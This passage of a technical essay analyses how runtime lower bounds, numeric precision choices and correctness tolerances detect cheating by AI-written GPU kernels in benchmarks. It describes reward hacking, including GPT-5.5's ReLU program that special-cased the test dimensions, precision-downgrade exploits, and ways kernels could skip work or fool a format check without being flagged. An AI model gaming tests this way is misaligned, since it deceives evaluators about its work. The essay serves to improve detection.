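The code shows that the first premise was the false one. Zhang and colleagues exposed the shortcut with additional tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1. On negative inputs, the output was wrong by as much as 1.0. Tests with other dimensions would have missed the exploit, because the program ran a working ReLU kernel on those inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the exploit deliberate. That word may not suit a language model, but a check for the test's exact dimensions is hard to explain as an ordinary bug.

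Negated inputs are a good test here because someone thought about what a program might do with all-positive inputs. The bound can be calculated from the dimensions of the matrix, the size of each number and the bandwidth of the GPU, without guessing how a program might cheat.

### How much work a program has to skip

Many programs that skip work skip only part of it, and whether the check flags them depends on how fast they would have been without cheating. Suppose that a kernel doing all the work would take

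full runtime = *t*<sub>SOL</sub> ÷ *e*

where *t*<sub>SOL</sub> is the bound and *e* is the kernel's efficiency. A perfect kernel has *e* = 1, and one that takes twice as long as the bound has *e* = 0.5. If the program skips a share *s* of the work and saves time in proportion, its runtime falls to

(1 − *s*) × *t*<sub>SOL</sub> ÷ *e*

The check flags the program if this is less than 0.9 × *t*<sub>SOL</sub>. Dividing both sides by *t*<sub>SOL</sub> and solving for *s* gives

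*s* > 1 − 0.9*e*

The check flags a perfectly efficient kernel if it skips more than 10% of its work, but flags a kernel with an efficiency of 0.5 only if it skips more than 55%.

Several published results give realistic values for *e*. NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention-4, a recent version of Dao's attention kernel, reaches 71% of the hardware's theoretical maximum. In Hari and colleagues' study, the fastest accepted kernel for each problem was typically 3.91 times as fast as PyTorch, while a kernel running at the bound would have been 7.46 times as fast. This implies an efficiency of about 0.52. Ordinary PyTorch code is much less efficient, judging by the ratios Huang and colleagues measured against the fused bound.

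The last column of the table gives 1 ÷ 0.9*e*, the largest speedup a program can gain by skipping work without being flagged.

| Kernel before it skips anything | *e* | Flagged if it skips more than | Largest unflagged gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs at the bound | 1 | 10% | 1.1x |
| FlashAttention-4 | 0.71 | 36% | 1.6x |
| Best kernels of Hari and colleagues | 0.52 | 53% | 2.1x |
| Takes twice as long as the bound | 0.50 | 55% | 2.2x |
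| PyTorch, single operations | 0.23 | 79% | 4.8x |
| PyTorch, short sequences | 0.046 | 96% | 24x |

The check catches smaller omissions in well-optimised kernels than in slow ones, because a fast program can't skip much work before its runtime becomes impossible. It should therefore catch smaller omissions as AI systems get better at writing kernels. The table also shows that the check limits how wrong an unflagged result can be. For example, skipping work can slightly more than double the speed of a kernel with an initial efficiency of 0.5 before the check flags it.

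The 10% margin has a small effect by comparison. Without it, the condition would be *s* > 1 − *e*, so the margin lets a program skip an additional 0.1*e* of its work. That is ten percentage points for a perfectly efficient kernel and five for one with an efficiency of 0.5.

The formula assumes that skipping work saves a proportional amount of time, which is often false. A program saves time only if it skips work that was limiting its speed. In the ReLU task, data movement sets the bound and the comparisons add almost no time. Suppose GPT-5.5's program had copied the input to a new matrix instead of returning the original. It would still have skipped every comparison, but it would have moved the same 12.9 billion bytes as an honest kernel and taken at least 2.68 ms, so the check wouldn't have flagged it. Cheating this way would also have gained almost no speed over a good honest kernel.

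### Excluding the result or reviewing it

Hari and colleagues remove every flagged attempt from their reported speedups. This is reasonable because each problem gets 40 attempts. If the check wrongly removes a legitimate kernel, the next-fastest accepted attempt takes its place, and the study somewhat understates what the system can do.

When a study excludes a program for running faster than the bound, it treats the program as faulty, but the bound may be wrong. If the bound is too high, the study loses its fastest honest kernels for that problem, and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. Huang and colleagues found that language models sometimes get bounds badly wrong. Hari and colleagues also started from a language model's estimates, but checked them against SOLAR, an outside reference.

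SOL-ExecBench treats a runtime below the bound as an "audit signal", which prompts a review of both the bound and the submitted kernel. This rule has no 10% margin. Lin and colleagues also conduct a review when one of their own baselines isn't slower than the bound. A person inspects each new baseline for cheating before the benchmark adopts it, so in that case an error in the bound is a likely cause.

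The benchmark needs such a rule because it uses the bound to calculate scores. Lin and colleagues wanted a measure of how close a kernel comes to the hardware's limit, which speedup doesn't provide. In their data, a kernel could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound. Their SOL score is

score = (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>) ÷ ((*T*<sub>k</sub> − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>) + (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>))

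where *T*<sub>k</sub> is the kernel's runtime, *T*<sub>b</sub> the runtime of an optimised baseline and *T*<sub>SOL</sub> the bound. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Very slow kernels score close to 0. The attention kernel from Cursor scored 0.9722.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the formula with a baseline of 100 and a bound of 50, in any unit of time. With these values it simplifies to 50 ÷ *T*<sub>k</sub>:

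| Kernel runtime | Score |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 |
| 100 (the baseline) | 0.5 |
| 75 | 0.67 |
| 50 (the bound) | 1 |
| 25 | 2 |
| 1 | 50 |

The last two scores are meaningless, since the scale is supposed to end at 1. They could still badly distort the benchmark's overall score, which is the average over all its problems. With 235 problems, a single score of 50 would raise the average by about 0.21. A false runtime can even produce a negative score if the baseline takes less than twice as long as the bound. For example, with a baseline of 80 and a bound of 50, a reported runtime of 10 scores −3.

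Capping the score at 1 would keep such values from distorting the average, but it would also give a perfect score to a program that did nothing. Lin and colleagues tried capped versions of the formula but chose the one above because it was simpler. With or without a cap, someone has to check the result before it counts.

The formula also rewards the same reduction in runtime more when the kernel is closer to the bound. In the example, cutting the runtime from 100 to 90 adds 0.06 to the score, while cutting it from 60 to 50 adds 0.17. An AI system that optimises for this score therefore has a strong incentive to get as close to the bound as possible, where a small error in the bound can make an honest kernel's runtime look impossible.

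Lin and colleagues at Cursor write that the SOL-ExecBench pipeline "invalidates the result" if an agent cheats and reports more performance than the GPU can deliver, which is a harsher response than an audit. Three of the article's four authors also worked on the benchmark, so the audit and the invalidation are probably different steps of the same process. A benchmark can withhold a score immediately and restore it if a review clears the program. This seems better than permanent exclusion wherever a wrong bound could make someone lose a place on a leaderboard.

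A reviewer can test the premises in order, starting with the easiest. Timing the program again with an external profiler tests the third premise. To test the first, the reviewer can run the program on inputs with different values, as Zhang and colleagues did, and read the code. If the program still appears to do the whole task, the reviewer has to recheck the operation count and the hardware figures behind the bound.

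Correcting a wrong bound also changes the scores of other kernels. If a reviewer lowers the bound in the example from 50 to 40, the score of a legitimate kernel with a runtime of 60 drops from 0.83 to 0.75.

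## Which numeric precision the bound should assume

A GPU's peak FLOP rate depends on numeric precision and is higher for formats with fewer bits. The same matrix product therefore has a different minimum time in each format a kernel might use. On an H100, the peak rates of the fastest and slowest common formats differ by a factor of about 30. The bound has to assume one format, and that choice affects which legitimate kernels the check flags and how much work a cheating kernel can skip without being flagged.

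A precision format sets how many bits represent a number and how those bits are divided between its scale and its digits. Numbers with fewer bits need smaller multiplication circuits, so a chip can do more multiplications at once, but the rounding errors are larger.

### Peak speeds on the H100

Ordinary FP32 arithmetic, with 32 bits per number, runs on the GPU's general-purpose units. The SXM version of the H100 has 16,896 of them, according to NVIDIA (2022). Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which at 1980 MHz gives

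16,896 × 2 × 1.98 × 10⁹ ≈ 66.9 trillion FLOPs per second

The tensor cores are much faster, but they multiply shorter numbers. For TF32 they use 19 of the 32 bits in each input. FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits, split differently between exponent and fraction, and FP8 has 8. The tensor cores can still add up the products in FP32, so an "FP16 kernel" is one that multiplies FP16 inputs, even if it keeps the sums in higher precision.

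The table gives peak rates for the H100 SXM in trillions of FLOPs per second.

| Arithmetic | Bits per input | Peak for ordinary matrices | Peak with structured sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 32 | 67 | n/a |
| TF32 | 19 | 495 | 989 |
| FP16 or BF16 | 16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

For the tensor cores, NVIDIA's product page lists only the figures in the last column. These figures, including the advertised TF32 rate, assume structured sparsity, in which two of every group of four numbers are zero, so the hardware can skip half the multiplications. Without sparsity, the rates are half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's H100 datasheet (2024). Lockwood's hardware notes list both sets of figures to one decimal place, and those without sparsity are 494.7, 989.4 and 1,978.9.

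The figure 989 is both the TF32 rate with sparsity and the FP16 rate without it, so copying the advertised TF32 figure gives the FP16 bound. Copying the advertised FP16 figure similarly gives the FP8 bound. These mistakes are hard to notice because a bound that is too low never flags a legitimate kernel.

Using the peak for the wrong version of the chip can instead make the check flag legitimate kernels. The H100 NVL has an FP16 peak of about 835 trillion operations per second for dense matrices. Using that figure for an SXM card at full clock speed would make the runtime bound 18% too high. Even with the 10% margin, the check would then flag legitimate FP16 kernels that run above 94% of the card's real peak.

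### The matrix example in four formats

The product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes 1.374 × 10¹¹ FLOPs in any format. With the clock locked at 1500 MHz, and the peak rates scaled down as in the TF32 calculation, the FP8 rate is about 1,499 trillion FLOPs per second. The compute time is then

1.374 × 10¹¹ ÷ 1.499 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.092 ms

In all four formats, the arithmetic takes longer than the 0.060 ms needed to move the data, so the compute time is the bound.

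| Arithmetic | Bound | The check flags runtimes under |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP32 | 2.71 ms | 2.44 ms |
| TF32 | 0.367 ms | 0.330 ms |
| FP16 or BF16 | 0.183 ms | 0.165 ms |
| FP8 | 0.092 ms | 0.083 ms |

Suppose an honest kernel uses FP16 and reaches a share *p* of the FP16 peak. Its runtime is 0.183 ÷ *p* milliseconds. A check based on the TF32 bound flags it if

0.183 ÷ *p* < 0.330, or *p* > 0.56

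A well-written FP16 kernel can exceed 56% of its peak throughput. One that matched FlashAttention-4's 71% would finish in 0.258 ms, well under the threshold. The TF32 bound would therefore flag good FP16 kernels as cheating and accept mediocre ones.

A bound based on ordinary FP32 is much worse, since it flags any legitimate TF32 kernel that exceeds 15% of the TF32 peak. Yet the reference program may itself use ordinary FP32. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab measured 3.81 ms for PyTorch's square matrix product in the enlarged KernelBench. If those matrices were also 4096 × 4096, PyTorch did about 36 trillion FLOPs per second, only 7% of the TF32 peak, so it was probably using ordinary FP32. An FP16 kernel that takes 0.33 ms would be more than eleven times as fast as PyTorch without skipping any work.

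### NVIDIA's choice

The tasks in the study by Hari and colleagues supply FP32 inputs and expect FP32 outputs, but agents may do the arithmetic in between at lower precision. The researchers use the TF32 bound to guide optimisation and the FP16 bound for flagging, to avoid falsely flagging kernels that legitimately use FP16 or BF16.

It makes sense to use different bounds for guiding optimisation and for flagging cheating, because errors in them have different consequences. An agent optimising a kernel compares the kernel's runtime with the bound to decide whether to try an ambitious change or a small one, so if the bound is too low, it may waste attempts on a speed that its arithmetic can't reach. If the bound used for flagging is too high, the study loses honest results.

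Hari and colleagues also use the FP16 bound to decide when to stop working on a problem. They simulated rules that stop work once the best kernel beats PyTorch and its runtime is within a set margin of the bound, with margins from 25% to 300%. A TF32 kernel running at peak TF32 speed takes twice as long as the FP16 bound, so the 25% rule would never stop work on it. This leads to extra attempts but doesn't remove any results.

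The H100 runs FP8 twice as fast as FP16, and µCUTLASS, the language that Hari and colleagues designed for their agents, supports FP8. The FP16 bound would therefore flag legitimate FP8 kernels that exceed 56% of peak FP8 speed. The FP16 bound is safe only if legitimate kernels for these tasks don't use FP8.

### Why the data still takes up four bytes per number

Lower precision speeds up the arithmetic in these tasks, but it doesn't reduce the data a kernel has to read and write, because the inputs are in main memory as FP32 and the outputs have to go back there as FP32. An FP16 kernel still reads 4 bytes for each input, converts it to FP16 on the chip, does the multiplications, and writes 4 bytes for each output.

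Converting the inputs to FP16 in a separate step would increase memory traffic from 4 to 8 bytes per input, because the GPU would read the 4-byte input, write a 2-byte copy and later read that copy. Hari and colleagues therefore leave the memory time of the matrix product at 0.060 ms when they switch from TF32 to FP16.

For a memory-bound task, the choice of format then makes no difference. The ReLU task from KernelBench has a bound of 3.85 ms on an H100 whether the calculation assumes TF32, FP16 or FP8. The same is true of other activation functions, normalisations, sums and matrix-vector products. Judging by their descriptions, about half of the single-operation problems that Hari and colleagues selected are memory-bound.

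Some tasks are compute-bound in one format and memory-bound in another. Multiplying two *N* × *N* matrices of 4-byte numbers has an intensity of

2*N*³ ÷ 12*N*² = *N* ÷ 6 FLOPs per byte

At 1500 MHz, the ridge point is 112 for TF32, 224 for FP16 and 448 for FP8. A product with *N* = 1024 has an intensity of 171, between the first two. Its arithmetic takes 5.7 microseconds in TF32 and 2.9 in FP16, while moving the data takes 3.8 in either case. Switching from TF32 to FP16 therefore lowers the bound by a third instead of a half, from 5.7 to 3.8 microseconds. Switching to FP8 wouldn't lower it further.

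Assuming 2 bytes per number because the arithmetic is 16-bit would lower the ReLU bound to 1.92 ms. No kernel that does the full computation could run that fast with FP32 inputs and outputs, so the change would only cause more cheating to be missed.

For a task that supplies 16-bit data, the bound should assume 2 bytes per value. The Stanford lab's sample calculation multiplies two 4096 × 4096 matrices stored in BF16, which gives a memory time of 0.029 ms and, at full clock speed, a bound of 0.138 ms. Assuming 4 bytes would double the memory time, and on a memory-bound task the check would flag good kernels. The byte count must match the task's storage format, while the peak rate depends on the arithmetic a kernel is allowed to use. In SOLAR, Huang and colleagues take the byte count from each array's declared format.

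Programs that keep data between calls are an exception. A program could convert a network's weights to FP16 once, store the copy, and read only 2 bytes per weight in every later call. If reading the weights takes most of the runtime, the program could finish in little more than half the calculated minimum, and the check would flag it. Hari and colleagues treat stored weights as a minor issue rather than gaming, because the results stay correct unless someone changes the weights in place.

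Precision also affects the cache-aware bound, even if the inputs and outputs stay in FP32. Numbers take up half as much on-chip memory when a kernel converts them to 16 bits, so the kernel can work on larger blocks and may need fewer repeated reads. A cache-aware bound that assumes 4 bytes per number on the chip could therefore be too high for an FP16 kernel. The fused bound avoids this problem by assuming unlimited cache.

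### What the FP16 bound misses

Using the FP16 bound to avoid wrongly flagging FP16 kernels makes the check less sensitive to cheating by kernels that use slower arithmetic. A TF32 kernel running at its peak speed has an efficiency of *e* = 0.5 against the FP16 bound, so it could skip up to 55% of its work without being flagged, compared with 10% against the TF32 bound.

For example, a TF32 kernel might compute only half the rows of the output and fill the rest with values that the correctness test accepts. At peak TF32 throughput, it would finish in about 0.183 ms. The TF32 bound would flag this runtime, but the FP16 bound would not.

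A kernel that uses ordinary FP32 could skip even more work without beating the FP16 bound. At peak FP32 speed, the full computation takes 2.71 ms, nearly 15 times as long as the bound, so the kernel could skip more than 90% of the work and still not be flagged.

Cheating programs that the bound doesn't flag can't report a time more than 10% below what a perfect FP16 kernel would need. If the task permits FP16, their reported speed is therefore at least close to what legitimate code could achieve. Other checks may catch some of these programs. Hari and colleagues, for instance, had a language model review the code.

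The lower bound therefore seems better for a study that drops every flagged result, as theirs does. If a flag only prompts a review, as it does for Lin and colleagues, the extra flags from a higher bound may be worth the reviewer's time.

### Four ways to choose the format

A benchmark could base its bound on the task's declared format, the fastest format the task permits, the fastest format on the chip, or the format each kernel uses. The table applies these policies to the 4096 × 4096 product, for a task that is declared in FP32 and permits FP16. The last two columns show how much of its work a kernel running at its own peak could skip before the check flags it. "None" means the check flags the kernel even if it does all the work.

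| Format assumed | Bound | Honest kernels flagged | TF32 kernel can skip | FP16 kernel can skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared format, read as ordinary FP32 | 2.71 ms | TF32 above 15% of its peak, FP16 above 8% | None | None |
| Declared format, read as TF32 | 0.367 ms | FP16 above 56% of its peak | 10% | None |
| Fastest permitted format (FP16) | 0.183 ms | No permitted kernels | 55% | 10% |
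| Fastest format on the chip (FP8) | 0.092 ms | No kernels | 78% | 55% |
| Format the kernel uses | 0.367 or 0.183 ms | No kernels, if the format is identified correctly | 10% | 10% |

**The declared format** is the easiest to apply because the task already specifies it. For example, the Stanford lab's guideline uses the BF16 peak for a BF16 problem. This is safe as long as no faster format is allowed.

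For FP32 tasks, the declared format could imply either of two peak throughputs, because PyTorch can multiply FP32 matrices with ordinary FP32 or TF32 arithmetic. The sample report from Hari and colleagues recorded one PyTorch setting that allowed TF32 and another set to "highest", which normally requests full FP32 precision. The language model that wrote the report assumed TF32. Ordinary FP32 would have given a bound more than seven times as high.

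Ambiguity about precision could affect many tasks. In SOL-ExecBench, 79 of the 235 problems are mainly in FP32, compared with 107 in BF16. The benchmark permits lower precision on some FP32 problems, so a bound based on the declared format could make honest solutions to them look impossibly fast.

A benchmark should publish the peak it assumes along with the bound, as the small program that Huang and colleagues use to illustrate SOLAR shows. The program's fused bound of 0.82 microseconds for 83.9 million FLOPs on the PCIe version of the H100 implies a peak of 102 trillion FLOPs per second. That matches none of NVIDIA's preliminary figures for the card, which were 48 trillion for ordinary FP32, 96 trillion for FP16 outside the tensor cores and 400 trillion for TF32 on the tensor cores.

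At the TF32 rate, the arithmetic would take only 0.21 microseconds, so moving the data would become the bottleneck and the bound would drop to about half a microsecond. With the published bound and a 10% margin, the check would flag a legitimate TF32 kernel that ran in 0.6 microseconds.

SOLAR's bounds held against PyTorch's own runtimes, but that says little about whether they are safe for kernels that switch to a faster format.

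Hari and colleagues in effect assume **the fastest permitted format**, since FP16 is the fastest they expect honest kernels to use. They report flags only for the FP16 bound, so we don't know how many honest kernels the TF32 bound would have removed. The main difficulty is deciding what the task permits. If a benchmark only sets a tolerance for the output, the fastest format that passes may vary between tasks, and a single precision for the whole benchmark could be too high for some and too low for others.

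Assuming **the fastest format on the chip** requires no judgement about the rules and never flags an honest kernel for its choice of precision. But the check becomes less sensitive whenever a new GPU adds a faster format. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, FP16 was the fastest floating-point format and twice as fast as TF32. The H100 added FP8, at four times the TF32 rate, and the newer B200 supports the 4-bit format NVFP4. With each addition, the bound for a task that needs TF32 would fall further below the runtimes of its honest kernels, even though the task can't use the new format.

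No published study appears to have used this policy for flagging. It might suit an audit of old kernels whose precision rules nobody wrote down, because a flag would still be strong evidence, though a pass would mean very little.

Basing the bound on **the format each kernel uses** would give the best results in principle. Instructions for the tensor cores specify the format of their inputs, so a profiler or a tool that reads machine code could identify it. The format would be easier to identify for kernels written in µCUTLASS, because the language requires each kernel to state the formats of its inputs, sums and outputs. Nobody seems to have tried basing a bound on this information.

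A program could fool a simple version of this check by doing most of its work in TF32 and adding a few FP16 instructions to get the lower bound, so the checker would have to measure how much of the work each format did. A program that returns a constant may contain no matrix instructions, which leaves no format to detect. In that case, the checker could assume the fastest permitted format.

The format may need checking only when it could change the outcome. In the matrix example, a runtime of 0.330 ms or more passes under both the TF32 and FP16 bounds, and one under 0.165 ms gets flagged under both. For a runtime in between, the checker would look for evidence that the kernel did its multiplications in a 16-bit format. If it did them in TF32, either the kernel skipped work or the timing or the bound is wrong. This would catch the kernel that calculated half its rows in 0.183 ms, while an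 FP16 kernel that did all the work in the same time would pass.

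## When low-precision arithmetic is legitimate

The FP16 bound suits a task only if the task permits FP16, and researchers differ on when it does. Hari and colleagues allow it in their FP32 tasks, and µCUTLASS offers steps that convert FP32 inputs to FP16 while rearranging them and convert the outputs back. Lin and colleagues list the same practice among the exploits they found in SOL-ExecBench, under the name precision downgrade. For example, a program computes an FP32 task in FP16 and converts the result to FP32 before returning it. This was the most common exploit they found, with 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions and 44% of the 589 they rejected.

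Yet Lin and colleagues also say that some problems don't need all 32 bits, and they allow lower precision if the input and output types match and the result meets strict tolerances. This is consistent with the 259 rejections if those kernels missed the tolerances or worked on problems that need full precision. The two positions differ on what the label "FP32" on a task means, even though four of the five researchers on the µCUTLASS study also worked on SOL-ExecBench.

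### Who needs FP32 accuracy

Weather forecasters are an example of users who need FP32 precision. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses FP32 for its daily forecasts. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes a test of ecTrans, a library that converts weather data between two mathematical representations. The test repeated the conversion and its inverse 1,000 times on data from a real simulation. With TF32, the errors in wind velocity were so large that NVIDIA left them off the graphs.

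FP16 would do no better, because it keeps the same number of significant bits as TF32. It also can't represent numbers above 65,504, whereas TF32 has the same range as FP32. If an AI system replaced an FP32 routine in such a program with one that silently used FP16, the forecasters would get a faster program with much larger errors.

Many other users only need an answer within some tolerance. Zhang and colleagues say neural networks lose negligible accuracy with TF32. Even some scientific programs need less precision than they were written to use. In NVIDIA's test of Quantum Espresso, a materials science program written for FP64, calculations with 39 significant bits instead of the usual 53 still agreed to 12 decimal digits, and the whole program ran nearly three times as fast. For these users, a ban on lower precision would waste much of the chip's speed. The Stanford lab favored these users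 when it chose a KernelBench tolerance that allows less precise arithmetic.

Either rule is reasonable, but the correctness test has to enforce the one the benchmark uses. The test's tolerance and inputs determine whether it does.

### Rounding error in a long dot product

Each number in a matrix product is a dot product, which the kernel computes by multiplying the numbers in a row by those in a column and adding up the results. Suppose the row and column each have 4,096 numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average product is ¼, so the correct answer is about 1,024.

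A low-precision kernel first rounds every input. FP16 keeps 11 significant bits, so 0.3 becomes 0.30005. The more precise of the two common FP8 variants keeps 4, so 0.3 becomes 0.3125. The tensor core then multiplies the rounded numbers and adds the products in FP32. The additions also introduce rounding errors, but these errors are too small to change the results below.

With *p* significant bits, the typical (root-mean-square) rounding error of an input is 0.218 × 2<sup>−*p*</sup>. Each product combines the errors of two inputs, but each of those errors is multiplied by a number below 1, and the typical error of a product comes to 0.816 times that of a single input. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in the sum, so the total grows with the square root of the number of products, which is 64:

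typical error ≈ 64 × 0.816 × 0.218 × 2<sup>−*p*</sup> ≈ 11.4 × 2<sup>−*p*</sup>

This gives a typical error of 0.0056 for FP16 and 0.71 for FP8. A 4096 × 4096 output matrix has 16.8 million elements, and the largest error among them is roughly five times the typical one. The kernel passes only if every element is within tolerance. If the absolute and relative tolerances are both 0.01, an element with a value of 1,024 may be off by 10.25. Setting both tolerances to 0.001 allows an error of 1.025, and setting both to 0.0001 allows 0.1025.

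| Input format | Typical error | Largest error | Strictest of the three tolerances it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 or TF32 | 0.0056 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| BF16 | 0.045 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| INT8 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| FP8 | 0.71 | 4 | 0.01 |
| NVFP4 | 3.3 | 17 | None |

INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, so a kernel has to scale the inputs before rounding them. It is more accurate than FP8 for evenly spread data because its steps are evenly spaced.

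An FP8 kernel would therefore pass on this task at the Stanford lab's tolerance of 0.01. Zhang and colleagues use 0.001 for FP32 tasks, which rules out FP8 but not INT8, although both run at the same peak rate. They give KernelBench's default as 0.0001, so the benchmark's tolerance seems to have changed between versions. A tolerance of 0.0001 rules out BF16 but not FP16, even though Hari and colleagues' bound is the same for both. None of these tolerances can separate FP16 from TF32.

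### How the inputs change the result

These results depend on the inputs all being positive. If the inputs are spread between −1 and 1, the rounding errors are as large as before, but positive and negative products cancel, and the outputs scatter around zero with a typical size of 21. For an output close to zero, the relative tolerance adds almost nothing to the allowed error, so even at the loosest of the three tolerances the error has to stay below about 0.01. With a typical FP16 error of 0.0056, thousands of the 16.8 million outputs would exceed that limit. The same FP16 kernel can therefore pass at a tolerance of 0.0001 when the inputs are all positive and fail at 0.01 when their signs are mixed.

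Bayraktar, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM*, give a formula for this effect. If an FP32 program computes the dot product of two lists *x* and *y*, each with *k* numbers, then, apart from very small terms,

relative error ≤ *k* × 2<sup>−24</sup> × *κ*, where *κ* = ‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖ ÷ |*x* · *y*|

Here ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* as a vector. The condition number *κ* measures how much the products cancel. It is about 1.3 for the positive inputs above and typically about 64 for inputs of both signs. Actual errors are usually 16 to 32 times smaller than the formula allows.

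KernelBench's usual inputs lie between 0 and 1, which makes low precision look better than it would on mixed data. Zhang and colleagues' extra tests don't correct this for a matrix product. Negating both matrices leaves their product unchanged. Multiplying both by 0.01 makes the test easier, because the outputs shrink to about 0.1 while the absolute tolerance stays at 0.001.

A stricter tolerance can reject legitimate kernels. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute this mainly to tasks with long sums, where a kernel that adds the numbers in a different order gets a slightly different result. GPT-5.5's average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the excluded kernels tended to be slow.

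Lin and colleagues vary the tolerance by task. For BF16 and FP32 problems, they run the reference program repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs, and add 25%. Each test also specifies what share of the outputs must match, so a good kernel need not fail because of a few results near zero. This seems better than using a single tolerance, which can be loose for one task and impossible to meet for another.

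### Speedups when PyTorch also uses TF32

Precision also affects the baseline a kernel is measured against. The PyTorch setting that allows TF32 can make large matrix products up to eight times as fast. If a benchmark leaves this setting off, a generated kernel can look fast just by calling a library routine that uses TF32.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by turning on TF32 in PyTorch. For short sequences of operations, GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.67 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were 12% slower on average. Adding the stricter input tests lowered the figure only slightly, to 0.85.

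The results differed for single operations because many of them involve no matrix product and gain nothing from TF32. The stricter tests lowered the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and correcting for TF32 then lowered it to 0.90. Over all tasks, the two corrections together reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.43 to 0.88. None of the seven models was faster than PyTorch on average at any difficulty level.

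These models wrote five versions of each kernel without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their code. The models could also do better when their kernels and PyTorch used the same precision from the start. In BF16, where PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 reached a speedup of 1.63 on the short sequences. Zhang and colleagues explain that the matrix product takes a smaller share of the total time in BF16, so a kernel gains more by fusing the remaining steps.

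The runtime bound can't be used to detect an unfair baseline, because a TF32 kernel that does all its work takes longer than the TF32 bound no matter how slow the PyTorch baseline is.

### Honest 8-bit and 4-bit kernels

The FP16 bound flags honest FP8 kernels that run above 56% of their peak rate. The same threshold applies to INT8, which has the same peak as FP8 on an H100. Published speeds suggest that good kernels can exceed it. For large matrices on the H100's generation of GPUs, NVIDIA reports that its matrix library, cuBLAS, ran up to 1.75 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, and at least 1.25 times as fast in all but one case. The bound flags a kernel once its speed exceeds the FP16 peak by 11%. An FP8 kernel that is 1.75 times as fast as its BF16 version reaches that speed if the BF16 version runs at 63% of its own peak, or 89% if the speedup is only 1.25.

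These library routines start with 8-bit data, but a kernel for an FP32 task has to convert its inputs first. For the product of two 4096 × 4096 matrices, a separate conversion step reads 134 million bytes and writes 34 million, which takes at least 0.050 ms. If the FP8 multiplication runs at 70% of peak, the total is 0.181 ms, just above the 0.165 ms threshold below which the check would flag the kernel.

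Larger matrices change the outcome because doubling *N* multiplies the conversion time by four and the arithmetic by eight. With *N* = 8192, the same kernel takes about 1.25 ms, which is below the 1.32 ms threshold, so the check flags it. False positives from 8-bit arithmetic are therefore most likely on large matrix products with a lenient tolerance.

Kernels that use 4-bit formats can run even further below the FP16 bound. NVIDIA measured up to 6,787 trillion FP4 operations per second on a GB200, which uses Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100. At that speed, a matrix product takes little more than a third of the FP16 minimum. Rounding FP32 inputs to 4 bits would fail all three tolerances in the example above, but some tasks are meant for low-precision formats. In SOL-ExecBench, 18 problems explicitly use FP8 and 15 use NVFP4. For these problems, an FP16 bound would flag good kernels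 that do what the task requires.

### Accurate results from low-precision hardware

Low-precision arithmetic can give a high-precision answer. In emulation, a kernel splits each number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on the fast low-precision units, and combines the results into an accurate product.

cuBLAS emulates FP32 with a method called BF16x9. An FP32 number has 24 significant bits and a BF16 number has 8, so three BF16 numbers can hold one FP32 number:

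*a* = *a*<sub>0</sub> + 2<sup>−8</sup>*a*<sub>1</sub> + 2<sup>−16</sup>*a*<sub>2</sub>

If *b* is split in the same way, the product *ab* expands into nine products of BF16 numbers, so the library does nine BF16 matrix products and adds them in FP32. According to Bayraktar and colleagues, the worst-case error is about the same as with ordinary FP32 arithmetic, and the result is more accurate in most cases. In the weather test, NVIDIA found that BF16x9 was at least as accurate as FP32 and made the matrix products 2.4 times as fast.

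Emulating FP32 with BF16x9 can beat a bound based on the GPU's ordinary FP32 units. NVIDIA reports that emulation on a B200 is three to four times as fast as native FP32 for the largest matrices it tested. If the native routine reaches more than 37% of its peak, the check will flag a kernel that is three times as fast. But BF16x9 can't beat the FP16 bound, because it does nine times the work at the same peak rate and so takes at least nine times as long as that bound.

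For FP64, cuBLAS uses the Ozaki scheme, which splits each number into 8-bit integers. INT8 is useful here because tensor cores can sum the products in 32-bit integers without rounding. With *s* pieces per number, the original scheme needs *s*(*s* + 1) ÷ 2 matrix products, or 36 for eight pieces.

*Ozaki Scheme II (2025)* describes a newer version that works with remainders, so it needs only one matrix product per divisor, or modulus. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, it could use the remainders after division by 19 and by 21. The remainders of 17 are 17 and 17, and those of 23 are 4 and 2. Multiplying the remainders for each divisor gives 17 × 4 = 68 and 17 × 2 = 34, which leave remainders of 11 and 13. The only number from 0 to 398 with these two remainders is 391, the correct product. With more divisors, the method can recover much larger numbers.

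*EmuGEMM* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) presents fused kernels for both versions, tested on a B200 and on a GH200, whose GPU has the same peak tensor-core rates as the H100 SXM. The table compares the results with the bounds. Speeds are in trillions of FLOPs per second, counting only the operations of an ordinary matrix product. The check would flag a kernel with a ratio below 0.9.

| Target accuracy | GPU | Emulated speed | Native peak | Runtime ÷ native bound | Runtime ÷ FP16 bound |
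|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About TF32 | GH200 | 516 | 495 | 0.96 | 1.9 |
| About FP32 | GH200 | 138 | 67 | 0.49 | 7.2 |
| FP64 | GH200 | 94 | 67 | 0.71 | 10.5 |
| FP64 | B200 | 165 | 40 | 0.24 | 13.6 |

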